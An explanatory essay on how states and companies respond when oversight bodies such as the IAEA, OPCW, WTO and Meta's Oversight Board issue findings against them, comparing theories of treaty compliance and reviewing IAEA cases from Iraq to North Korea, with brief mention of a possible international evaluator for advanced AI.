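# What happens when an oversight body's findings are ignored

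## What oversight bodies find, and what it means to ignore them

International oversight bodies check whether governments and companies keep rules they have accepted. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to make sure that states without nuclear weapons are not building them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does similar work on chemical weapons. The World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on trade disputes between governments, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews its decisions on users' posts. All four issue findings, which are formal statements that a state or company has broken a rule, or that the body cannot verify whether it has. Governments and companies sometimes ignore these findings. Anyone who wants an international evaluator for advanced AI, a body that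 would test powerful models on behalf of several states, has to consider what happens when they do.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council, a political body that can impose penalties. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China are two of the Council's five permanent members, each of which can veto a resolution by voting against it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) explains. For that reason Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour, in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), thought Council action unlikely. The Council did meet on the matter in October, over Russian and Chinese objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), a report by Iran's state broadcaster,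 Press TV. The referral may still never lead to a penalty.

### From monitoring to penalty

Between an inspector's visit and a sanction lie five links: monitoring, finding, demand, escalation and penalty. Different people usually hold different links.

IAEA inspectors compare a state's accounts with camera footage, samples and satellite images. A mismatch involving roughly enough material for a bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for example) goes to the Director General, and the state gets a chance to explain it. Olli Heinonen, who once ran the agency's safeguards department, describes this process in *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. He adds that agency staff have sometimes avoided the word "non-compliance" in their reports and left that judgement to the Board.

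Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board must call on a state in breach to put things right "forthwith", and must report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing, the Board may cut off technical help or ask for equipment back. These steps are escalation tools, as is suspension of rights, which takes away a member's vote, seat or offices while the treaty still binds it. At the IAEA, suspension needs a recommendation from the Board and two-thirds of the votes at the General Conference. Under a simpler rule, a member two years behind on its dues loses its vote unless the Conference makes an exception. One Board member sat out the Iran vote because of arrears, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every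 state.

Commentators disagree about how firmly the Board is bound to report. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out that the Statute's wording makes the sequence automatic, since it uses "shall" for every step. But under the model agreement that states actually sign, the Board "may" report when the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. Heinonen takes this to leave the decision with the Board. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, thinks the drafters meant "may" to let the Board report on strong suspicion, without proof, but not to let it withhold a breach it has already found. The negotiating history supports Carlson, but in practice the Board has treated reporting as a separate decision. It found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it the following February. The report of September 2026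 rests on a finding of 12 June 2025 and needed its own resolution, as The Express Tribune (2026) noted.

The OPCW divides the work in much the same way, though its treaty is vaguer about who decides. *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp 2019) draws on thirteen years inside the organisation's secretariat. Staff establish the facts, and the Executive Council, a committee of 41 states, makes an ultimately political judgement about compliance. Some of the treaty's negotiators had wanted each state to judge for itself. The Council can decide by two-thirds of its members, which commentators explain as a way to reach prompt decisions that no single state can hold up. For about fifteen years it worked by consensus anyway, and delayed or avoided decisions on which members did not agree. Under the treaty article headed *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance,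 Including Sanctions*, the Conference of all member states may suspend the rights of a state that does not do what the Council asks. The Conference may also recommend collective measures, and it must take especially grave cases to the UN.

At the WTO, a panel, usually of three people, rules on one government's complaint against another. The ruling becomes binding unless every WTO member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for authorised retaliation, which is permission to withdraw trade benefits from the loser up to a set amount. The loser can avoid this by making an "appeal into the void". The appeal goes to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it, so the ruling never becomes binding.

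Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It must also respond publicly to the Board's broader policy recommendations, but it does not have to adopt them.

| | IAEA | OPCW | WTO | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it oversees | States with safeguards agreements | States that have joined the chemical weapons treaty | Member governments, on complaints by other members | Meta |
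| Who makes the finding | Inspectors report facts; the Board of Governors declares non-compliance | The secretariat establishes facts; the Executive Council judges compliance | A panel for each dispute | A panel of Oversight Board members |
| Who votes on it | The Board of Governors, by simple majority | The Executive Council, by two-thirds of all its members | All members; the ruling stands unless all of them reject it | The full Oversight Board, by majority |
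| Does it bind? | The safeguards agreement binds, and the Board can make urgent access compulsory | The treaty binds; the Council requests a correction | Yes, once members adopt it | Yes for single posts; no for policy recommendations |
| Highest step available | Referral to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions | Suspension of rights by the Conference, or referral to the UN | Authorised retaliation by the winner | Public criticism |
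| Who can block that step | Any permanent member can veto sanctions, though not the referral | More than a third of the votes can stop a suspension; any permanent member can veto sanctions | The loser, by an appeal into the void | Nobody can stop the criticism, and Meta is free to disregard it |

Most problems arise after the inspectors have finished. In the eight IAEA cases that Heinonen studied, no member state openly challenged the staff's technical findings, even when states disagreed about what to do with them. Iran's foreign ministry now goes further by denying any non-compliance and blaming the American and Israeli attacks for the situation, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

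### Three ways to ignore a finding

The most obvious way to ignore a finding is to refuse to correct the breach. The finding stands and is public, but the state or company carries on as before. Iran did this after the Security Council ordered it in 2006 to halt certain nuclear activities, and several sanctions resolutions followed.

Inability to comply is easy to mistake for refusal. The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of 29 April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons, breaching a central promise of the treaty, but both were still destroying them. The OPCW spent more than a year negotiating a response, which set timelines and required regular reports and site visits. It avoided using the treaty's sanctions article to preserve the cooperation it still needed. Counting every missed deadline as defiance would include both countries, which seems wrong, although a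 smaller country might fairly wonder whether it would have been treated as patiently.

A state or company can also prevent an oversight body from reaching a finding on the substance by withholding the sites, data or content it needs. The drafters of the IAEA's model agreement expected this. They doubted that inspectors would ever catch a state with a weapon, so they let the Board act when the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material has been diverted. Carlson argues that refusing to cooperate is enough for a finding of non-compliance, without any conclusion about weapons. The Board took this course in 1993, after North Korea refused a special inspection. According to *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran* (2025), a British government statement, the Board did something similar in its June 2025 resolution on Iran. It found non-compliance, and it also found that the Director General's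 inability to vouch for the programme raised questions for the Security Council.

A finding of this kind puts pressure on the state, but whoever has to decide on the next step still does not know what inspectors would have found. A major safety problem can justify keeping inspectors out for a time, provided that the state and the agency promptly agree on another way to do the job. Carlson's test is whether the state makes a good-faith effort to find one. Iran's ambassador told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Whether that excuses Iran depends on what it offers instead.

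The most thorough method is to disable the body by taking away its mandate, members or money, and an ally with a vote often does this for the accused party. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint UN and OPCW team to establish who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Once the team began to name the Syrian armed forces, Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate several times, and the work stopped. On 17 September 2026, eight days after the IAEA's referral, Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported that eleven of the Council's fifteen members had voted for it. Russia argued that the resolution that kept the Iranian file open had expired in October 2025, so the Council had no basis even to meet on it. Whatever the merits of that argument,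 a closed body issues no new findings that anyone could be seen to ignore.

### Whether the body made the difference

Compliance means that conduct matches the rule. An oversight body is effective only if it caused that match, so compliance alone does not show that the body was effective.

OPCW member states suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 over the government's repeated use of poison gas, the first time they had done this to any member. They restored those rights on 9 July 2026, after Syria had opened undeclared weapons sites to inspectors and shown it was willing to destroy the hidden stockpiles, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The cooperation came from the people who replaced Bashar Assad after he lost power in 2024, so it is weak evidence that the penalty worked. The prospect of getting the vote back may have given them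 one more reason to cooperate.

Libya and Romania raise a different difficulty. In both countries the correction began before the finding, so the finding cannot have caused it. In 1992 Romania's new government disclosed experiments that the old regime had hidden. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, and the Board declared its past conduct non-compliant the following March. The agency may still deserve credit for prompting disclosure. South Korea admitted to secret enrichment experiments in 2004 while submitting its first declaration under a stricter inspection agreement, and the duty to declare seems to have led to the admission before any finding. Such effects are hard to see in the record, because an inspectorate that deterred everybody would have no cases, just like one that never caught anybody.

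A state can also be out of compliance while still cooperating with the oversight body. The United States and Russia both missed the 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons, but they kept destroying them under OPCW monitoring. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

### Ignored out of how many?

How often states ignore the IAEA depends on which cases are counted. Heinonen counts eight breaches that the Director General had brought to the Board by early 2020. The Board sent four of them to the Security Council for action (Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria). It sent Romania and Libya for information only, because they had already taken corrective steps. It did not send South Korea or Egypt. Carlson counts six cases of non-compliance, including the two sent for information.

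In early 2020 two of these states, North Korea and Syria, were still refusing inspectors access to key locations. The share of cases being ignored depends on the base. It was a quarter of the eight breaches that reached the Board, a third of the six non-compliance findings, and half of the four cases in which the state had not already begun to put matters right. It was about one in a hundred of the roughly 180 states that the agency inspects under comprehensive agreements. The four contested cases are the best base for judging whether findings have any force, because a state that has already confessed tells us little about what a finding can do to one that has not. But with only four cases, a single country moves the result by 25 percentage points. Iran has since done so, as Heinonen did not list it among the holdouts in 2020 and the Board now treats it as one.

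Oversight bodies also influence the count of ignored findings by choosing what to call a finding. Carlson notes that the IAEA still has no agreed definition of non-compliance, and that the Board judged the South Korean and Egyptian breaches very serious but did not call them non-compliance. The agency's staff settled other, lesser cases without referring them to the Board. At the OPCW, years of deciding by consensus kept awkward questions from coming to a decision. A cautious body that issues findings only when it expects a state to listen will look more effective than one that is willing to issue findings a state may ignore.

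Then somebody has to judge whether the state or company has complied with the finding, and whoever does so is seldom neutral. Meta publishes its own account of which recommendations it has carried out, and the Oversight Board keeps a separate tally. A government that loses at the WTO announces that it has complied, and the winner may ask for a second panel if it disagrees. Members of the Security Council disagree about whether there is anything left to judge on Iran. Russia's delegation says the Council has finished with the nuclear issue, while the United States and its European allies are asking it to hold Iran to account.

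## Five views of what makes a finding count

When the United States and Russia missed their deadline, the OPCW responded with timetables and site visits. When Iran kept enriching uranium, the Security Council responded with sanctions. Whether either response made sense depends on why governments break rules, and scholars of treaties have disagreed about that since the early 1990s. Their answers, and some from economists, fall into five views. Most of these writers were discussing treaty compliance in general, but oversight bodies issue findings only when compliance has failed or is in doubt. Claims about how most governments behave most of the time may therefore not apply to the few named in a finding.

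### Capacity

The capacity view holds that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, gave its classic statement in *On Compliance* (1993), an article that grew into the book *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They traced most apparent breaches to three causes other than intent.

One cause of noncompliance is unclear wording. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the WTO, banned import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese steel, the Nixon administration's lawyers arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". No government had set a quota, so lawyers could argue in good faith about whether anyone had broken the rule. Another cause is lack of means. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy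 the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported how much they used. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help. The third cause is time. Changing a whole industry takes years, so on any given day some countries will still be working toward compliance, as the United States and Russia were with their chemical weapons.

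Chayes and Chayes argue that officials also keep to treaties out of habit. Ministries do not have time to recalculate every month whether keeping a promise is still in the state's interest, and anyone inside a bureaucracy who proposes an outright breach has a lot to justify. They consider sanctions expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so they favour money and technical help, openness about who is doing what, and better ways of settling disputes over wording. For stubborn cases they recommend "jawboning", in which the organisation makes the government explain itself and answers each excuse in turn, until the government must either comply or openly defy the rule, "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state".

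Their main example is a radar station the Soviet Union built at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. A 1972 treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only along a country's borders, and this one stood about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Moscow claimed for years that the station tracked objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar.

The example is weaker than it looks because Washington had tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar, so Moscow risked losing that progress as well as the argument. Chayes and Chayes also report that Japan accepted a temporary ban on whaling only after the United States threatened trade sanctions. They allow for coercion in egregious cases, and they admit that nobody can prove their starting assumption that states generally tend to comply. They adopt it because it helps people who want to improve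 compliance. That is a fair reason for a mediator, but it is less reassuring to an inspector whom a government has turned away.

### Penalty

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted the evidence but not the conclusion. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), they imagine a school board member who wants to know whether music rehearsals are worth the money. She attends concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent, and in a neighbouring district that has made no cuts. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. She has missed the fact that an orchestra with little time to rehearse picks easier music.

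Governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break, so high compliance without penalties may show only that they agreed to easy things. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Many celebrated agreements are shallow by this measure. SALT II, an American-Soviet arms agreement, left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol.

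Their model of a trade deal shows why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. Only the threat of a return to high tariffs stops them from cheating. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. In their worked example, two rounds of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5 per cent cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter it on a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

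They also found breaches that can't be explained by a country misreading a treaty or lacking resources. For example, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced.

Three later arms treaties fit the argument badly, because they required deep cuts in missiles, conventional forces and long-range nuclear weapons without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody knows what its successors would have built without the treaties. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for their argument. They make a bigger concession near the end of the article, writing that changes in technology, prices, politics and ideas have done more for compliance than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They still prefer enforcement because policymakers know how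 to threaten a penalty but not how to change prices or ideas. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, a later paper by Downs, describes the rival school as thinking formal penalties almost irrelevant, which is a more extreme position than Chayes and Chayes had taken.

### Publicity

Both camps look mainly at what governments do to one another. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, points out in *Compliance mechanisms* (2009) that governments often do nothing with the information international bodies give them, neither rewarding states that comply nor punishing those that don't. If states still comply, the pressure must come from someone else.

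On the publicity view, the pressure to comply comes from inside the country. In *Why Comply?* (2005), Dai builds a game-theoretic model in which a government's decision depends on how much the domestic groups that care about the rule can hurt it at an election, and how much they know about whether it is complying. Dai illustrates the model with Europe's agreements on acid rain. An inspectorate cannot give these groups votes, but it can give them knowledge. It should therefore matter most where citizens cannot see the breach for themselves, so more for a hidden centrifuge hall than for a dying forest. Dai had earlier noted that arrangements for gathering such information vary widely, with nuclear inspectors at one end and most human rights bodies at the other.

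Investors can play the same role as voters. Beth Simmons, another political scientist, studied a promise that members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can make under Article VIII of its treaty not to restrict payments for foreign trade and similar transactions. The IMF neither rewards members for signing nor punishes them for staying out. Simmons argued that governments sign to convince doubtful markets, and that breaking a public promise damages their credibility. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), she and Daniel Hopkins describe signing as putting more of a government's reputation at risk. A finding that the government broke its promise would then damage that reputation.

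Publicity can also mobilize opponents of compliance. Duck of Minerva's *International Institutions Mobilize* (2013) relays the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin's objection that the people who stand to lose from compliance matter too. An adverse ruling on a steel tariff alerts steelworkers as well as carmakers. The mechanism also depends on someone at home being able to punish the government. North Korea has no opposition party that could use an IAEA report against the regime. Meta has no electorate, though it does have users, advertisers and regulators.

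### Market access

A market-access condition is a rule under which the subject of a bad finding loses customers, finance, routes or supplies. Banks, ports or customs officers apply it in their ordinary work, so it does not depend on a shocked public or a vote to punish anybody.

William Nordhaus, an economist, gave the idea its best-known form for climate policy. Every country gains when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the work to them, which economists call free-riding. IIASA's *A new model for climate treaties* (2014) reports a lecture in which Nordhaus blamed free-riding for the failure of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which countries left as soon as cuts became expensive. "There were no penalties for dropping out," he said. His *Climate Clubs* (2015) models an alternative in which countries that cut emissions put a small trade penalty on those that do not. In the model, a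 large group of countries held together with a small penalty, but without one, groups held together only to make minimal cuts. Proposals to certify countries' AI rules and restrict trade with those that fail borrow this design.

Nordhaus's result comes from a model. The rules on oil tankers are a real case, which Chayes and Chayes cite in support of their view and Downs and colleagues cite in support of theirs. From 1954 to 1978 the international shipping organisation limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Hardly anyone could check whether tankers complied, and the limits achieved little. In 1978 the organisation began to require new tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the water that ships pump overboard. Compliance with this rule came close to 100 per cent.

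Chayes and Chayes credit a rule that authorities could easily check, and a shift in domestic politics as environmental groups gained ground and the big oil companies changed sides. Downs and colleagues credit the penalty, because ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate. One day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. Both explanations are needed, since inspectors could see a missing tank and ports could make it expensive without a council having to vote on each ship.

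The method requires someone, usually a rich country, to control access to something the subject needs. Downs and colleagues quote Chayes and Chayes as objecting that the legitimacy of unilateral sanctions is "deeply suspect" because only major powers can impose them.

### Power

Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, find none of this surprising. Machiavelli advised rulers to break their word when keeping it would hurt them, and Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the last century, wrote that states "will keep their bargains as long as it is in their interest". Simmons noted in a review of the field that Morgenthau would still have granted that compliance is fairly widespread. Realists explain this by saying that governments sign what suits them, and that strong ones can refuse the rest. The United States sponsored more than a decade of negotiations for a treaty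 on the law of the sea, then derailed the result when a new administration disliked it.

The selection effect that Downs and colleagues found in the content of treaties also operates on membership. Suppose ten countries consider a treaty banning a pesticide. Seven have already stopped using it and sign, while the three that depend on it stay out. Compliance is then 100 per cent among members and zero among non-members, although the treaty has changed no country's behaviour. Now suppose one of the three gives up the pesticide in order to join. The two rates stay the same, even though the treaty has now changed one country's behaviour, so comparing them doesn't show whether the treaty had an effect.

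Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used Simmons's data on IMF members from 1967 to 1997 to try to measure the effect of signing Article VIII, a promise not to restrict payments. Because countries chose whether to sign, those that did may already have been more likely to keep payments open. In the years before they signed, the share of future signatories that restricted payments fell from 70 to 31 per cent, so most of the change came before the promise. The IMF usually urged members to sign only once they had removed their restrictions. After allowing for unmeasured reasons for signing, von Stein found that the promise made a country 13 percentage points less likely to restrict payments in its first year of open payments, and made almost no difference from the second year on. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that the usual method had credited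 to the treaty.

Simmons and Hopkins replied that signing can both screen governments and bind them. A government that intends to commit itself may ease its restrictions before signing, in which case the treaty also caused some of the early improvement. They showed that von Stein's results depended heavily on how she had handled time, and that one of her variables predicted signing so well that it made the estimates unreliable. They then paired signatories with non-signatories that were almost identical on dozens of measures, such as income, trade and past restrictions. The year after signing, signatories were about 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions, though the plausible range was 4 to 43 points. Pairing cannot rule out the effects of unmeasured differences, such as a finance minister's determination.

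Even on von Stein's figures, promises have some effect. But she suggests that a legal commitment does little to constrain a government once the conditions that led it to sign have changed. This matters more for findings, because an oversight body is most likely to issue an adverse one after just such a change, such as a coup, a war or a new leader.

### A simple inequality

A short formula helps to compare the views. A state or company complies with a finding if

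r + p × s > b

Here b is what the offender gains from the breach, s is the size of the penalty, p is the chance that anyone imposes it, and r is the harm the offender suffers from bad publicity. The core of the formula comes from Downs and colleagues, who argue that a penalty must at least cancel out the offender's gain from the breach. Whether the penalty matches the harm to others affects its fairness but not deterrence. The left side of the formula is the leverage behind a finding, including anything the body, or others acting on its findings, can impose or withhold.

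Suppose a state gains 10 from its breach and would lose 2 to bad publicity and 20 to sanctions. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that the oversight body will refer the case to the Security Council, and a 75 per cent chance that enough members will then vote for sanctions. Multiplying these gives p = 0.6. The left side is 2 + 0.6 × 20 = 14, which is more than 10, so the state complies.

If the state has an ally that would veto sanctions four times out of five, p falls to a fifth of its previous value, or 0.12. The left side drops to 4.4, and the state carries on. To restore compliance by threats alone, sanctions would have to cost it about 67 instead of 20. Even a one-in-three chance of a veto would have been enough to stop the threat from working. If the veto is certain, p is zero and no sanction makes any difference.

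| Situation (b = 10 throughout) | r | p | s | r + p × s | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 2 | 0.6 | 20 | 14 | Yes |
| Ally vetoes four times in five | 2 | 0.12 | 20 | 4.4 | No |
| Ally certain to veto | 2 | 0 | 20 | 2 | No |
| Ally certain to veto, but a very costly scandal at home | 11 | 0 | 20 | 11 | Yes |
| Small market penalty, almost certain | 2 | 0.95 | 9 | 10.55 | Yes |

As in the Security Council, vetoes can block findings in trade disputes. Under GATT, either side could veto the panel's report and any retaliation, and members authorized retaliation only once in the agreement's history. The WTO removed that veto, but losing governments have since regained much of it by "appealing into the void", which means appealing to an Appellate Body that no longer has enough members to hear cases.

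Each view concentrates on a different part of the formula. Capacity writers want to lower b. When a government lacks money or engineers, its "gain" from a breach is mostly the cost it avoids, and outside help can pay that cost. They add that openness also lowers b, because a secret programme is worth less once everybody knows about it. Penalty writers concentrate on p and s, and publicity writers on r. A market-access condition makes up for a modest s with a p close to 1. Realists expect a great power to hold a veto and to have signed only treaties under which b was already small.

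The formula also assumes that the body reports a finding. If the state has an even chance of shutting the body down before it reports, the whole left side is halved, from 14 to 7 in the first row of the table. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real government, and Chayes and Chayes make the same complaint about a similar economic formula for how much enforcement to buy. The numbers are useful only for showing which changes matter most.

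### Where the views part

The record of actual findings can help to settle six disputes between these views.

1. Does referral work? Penalty writers expect it to work only when the accused state believes that the Security Council will act. Publicity writers think that a referral can hurt even if the Council does nothing. On the capacity view it may harden a government that was still willing to talk.

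2. Does exclusion work? Suspension of rights costs a state little in money, so on the penalty view it should rarely outweigh a serious breach. Capacity writers would worry that it ends the conversation. Yet when Japan accepted a ban on the ivory trade in 1989, one of the pressures on it was the prospect that the treaty's next conference would not meet in Kyoto. Another was a hint of American trade sanctions, so the case does not settle much.

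3. Does retaliation work? It should, according to Downs and colleagues, if it costs the loser more than the breach is worth. Chayes and Chayes fear that one retaliation leads to another. A realist would ask who is retaliating against whom, because a small country that shuts out a large one's goods may mostly hurt itself.

4. Does publicity work alone? The best test is a body with no other tool, whose subject has at most a duty to reply, which means answering a recommendation in public without having to follow it.

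5. Can the subject disable the body? This should trouble publicity writers most, since their mechanism runs on a steady supply of findings. Market-access conditions look sturdier, because a port or a bank can go on applying a rule after an international committee has lost its mandate, at least until the old findings go stale.

6. Does the answer change for great powers? On the power view it changes almost everything. For penalty writers a great power is an ordinary case with a very low p. Chayes and Chayes think that persuasion can move even the strongest states, and they rest much of that claim on Krasnoyarsk.

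## Reporting states to the UN Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Syria's reactor

The IAEA's record is the best evidence on whether referring states to the Security Council works. By 2015 the agency had handled more cases of non-compliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined, according to *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015). Apart from Iran, the agency's Board has found five states in breach of their safeguards agreements, under which they open their nuclear activities to inspection. Romania and Libya had begun to correct their breaches before the Board acted, Iraq had just lost a war, and North Korea and Syria resisted for years.

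### From the inspector to the Council

After an inspection, the agency sends the government a statement of what it checked and any discrepancies it found. Most discrepancies are minor, and some are caused by broken equipment. If a serious one persists, the head of the safeguards department takes it to the Director General, who can call in the ambassador, write to a minister or fly to the capital. Settling the matter privately spares the state embarrassment, and spares the agency too if its suspicion was wrong. If private talks fail, the Director General reports to the Board, and agency experts usually explain the evidence at a separate briefing.

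The Board can find non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute without proof of a bomb. According to Carlson, the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities, so the evidence must show that the state more likely than not diverted material. Members prefer consensus and vote only when they cannot reach it.

Findlay points out that the Statute only requires the Board to report a state to the Security Council, although diplomats call this "referring" the state. The Board keeps the case, and the Council is free to ignore it.

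A report to the Board can also work without going to the Security Council. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that he could no longer verify the fuel at one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He did not accuse either country of a breach, but the reports created enough political pressure that both governments accepted extra safeguards.

| State | Finding | Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | Security Council's response | Outcome |
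|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | 31, 1, 3 | Had already ordered disarmament in April 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme; the Council lifted the last weapons-related sanctions after 19 years |
| Romania | June 1992 | No vote | None requested | Settled within two months of disclosure |
| North Korea | April 1993 | 28, 2, 4 | A statement and a resolution, without penalties | A freeze from 1994 to 2002 |
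| North Korea | February 2003 | 31, 0, 2 | No sanctions until the first nuclear test in 2006 | Six nuclear tests by 2017; no inspectors since 2009 |
| Libya | March 2004 | No vote | A statement of welcome | Programme removed; case closed after four and a half years |
| Syria | June 2011 | 17, 6, 11 | None | Case closed after 15 years, under a new government |

### Iraq, Romania and Libya

In Iraq's case, the Council acted before the Board did. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Inspectors uncovered the secret nuclear work while carrying out that order, so the Council already knew about it when the Board made its finding in July. Iraq, which was a member of the Board, cast the only vote against the finding.

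Iraq's defeat and the inspections that followed ended its nuclear programme, but governments ignored a later finding in Iraq's favour. In 1997 the agency reported that it had a "technically coherent picture" of the programme, which did not differ significantly from Iraq's own account. American officials disputed the questions that the agency wanted to close, because a clean result would have helped governments that wanted to lift the sanctions. The United States led an invasion in 2003, and its search teams found no nuclear weapons programme. The agency had no set procedure for declaring a state back in compliance, and the Council lifted the last weapons-related sanctions only in December 2010. This is a problem for the penalty view, because the threat of a penalty gives a government a reason to comply only if complying ends the penalty.

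Romania's old regime secretly separated 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985, a small fraction of what a bomb needs. The new government asked for an inspection in April 1992, and in June the Board sent the case to the Council "for information purposes". Mohamed ElBaradei, then an adviser at the agency and later its Director General, wrote that the new government wanted to discredit the old one.

Libya was a far more serious case. It had spent over a decade trying to enrich uranium and had acquired bomb designs. British and American officials negotiated with it for months and visited more than ten sites before the IAEA heard about any of this. After Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programs, the Board again reported the case to the Council "for information purposes". Libya wanted this wording because it feared that a Council member might use an ordinary referral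 to justify an attack, as had happened with Iraq. Board members also hoped that lenient treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate.

Libya gave up its weapons program through a bargain made outside the referral process. It wanted the United States to lift sanctions that remained in place over other matters, so penalties may deserve some credit that referral does not. The agency verified the result, as Libya had insisted when the British and Americans planned to remove the equipment without the agency.

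### North Korea

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, in December 1985. It had 18 months to conclude a safeguards agreement and took more than six years. When inspectors arrived in May 1992, the plutonium they sampled did not match North Korea's account of when it had produced it. The gap was only 60 grams, below the 100 grams the agency usually counts as a discrepancy. Heinonen, then an inspector, suspected there was more and argued for telling the Director General, Hans Blix.

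At first the agency acted in line with the capacity view. North Korea was isolated and might not have understood the rules, so agency officials held several rounds of talks with its government and suggested corrections to its declaration. Blix asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites because "inspections" sounded more threatening. North Korea still refused. In February 1993 the United States showed the Board satellite photographs of the sites, the first time any country had shared intelligence with it. The Board unanimously called for access, and two weeks later North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT.

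The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993, with China and Libya voting against, and reported it to the Council within a week. The Council issued a mild statement and, after another month of argument, passed a resolution that only "called upon" North Korea to comply, because China opposed anything stronger. In June 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon, which made it harder for inspectors to reconstruct past plutonium production. The Board then suspended most technical aid, and North Korea left the agency three days later.

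The United States was seeking support for UN sanctions when former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and helped restart talks, which led to the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea froze five nuclear facilities in return for fuel oil, two reactors of a type less suited to making weapons material, and better relations with the United States. Inspectors could monitor the freeze but not investigate the original breach. North Korea was to receive key reactor parts only after the agency certified its full compliance, which the agency never did.

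ElBaradei complained that the deal left North Korea in automatic non-compliance. He was right, but the deal also stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, which referral had failed to do. The finding contributed indirectly to that halt by helping to cause the crisis that led the United States to negotiate.

The deal collapsed after American officials said in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. In February the Board reported the country to the Council again, this time with no votes against, but the Council could not agree on a response. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb on 9 October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions five days later, thirteen and a half years after the first finding. By then it had to persuade North Korea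 to give up a bomb, which is harder than persuading a government not to build one.

A second deal, which North Korea reached with five other countries in February 2007, worked a little better for a while. Inspectors sealed Yongbyon that summer, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. It carried out five more tests by September 2017, and the Council responded with ever wider sanctions, which eventually covered coal exports and the wages of North Koreans working abroad.

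The penalty view explains much of this. North Korea had good reason to doubt that China would let the Council act, so p in the formula was low until a test made inaction embarrassing. Realists would add that a weapon is worth more to an isolated government than almost anything the Council could take away. Publicity had little effect in a country without free elections.

### What sanctions achieve in general

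North Korea is an extreme case among sanctioned countries. The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott. The 1990 edition scores 115 cases since 1914 from 1 to 4 on how far the target gave way and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores. It counts 9 or more out of 16 as a success, and 40 cases, or about 34 per cent, met that standard. A 2007 edition with more cases found the same rate. Sanctions with modest aims succeeded about half the time, while those meant to weaken a country's military succeeded less than a third of the time.

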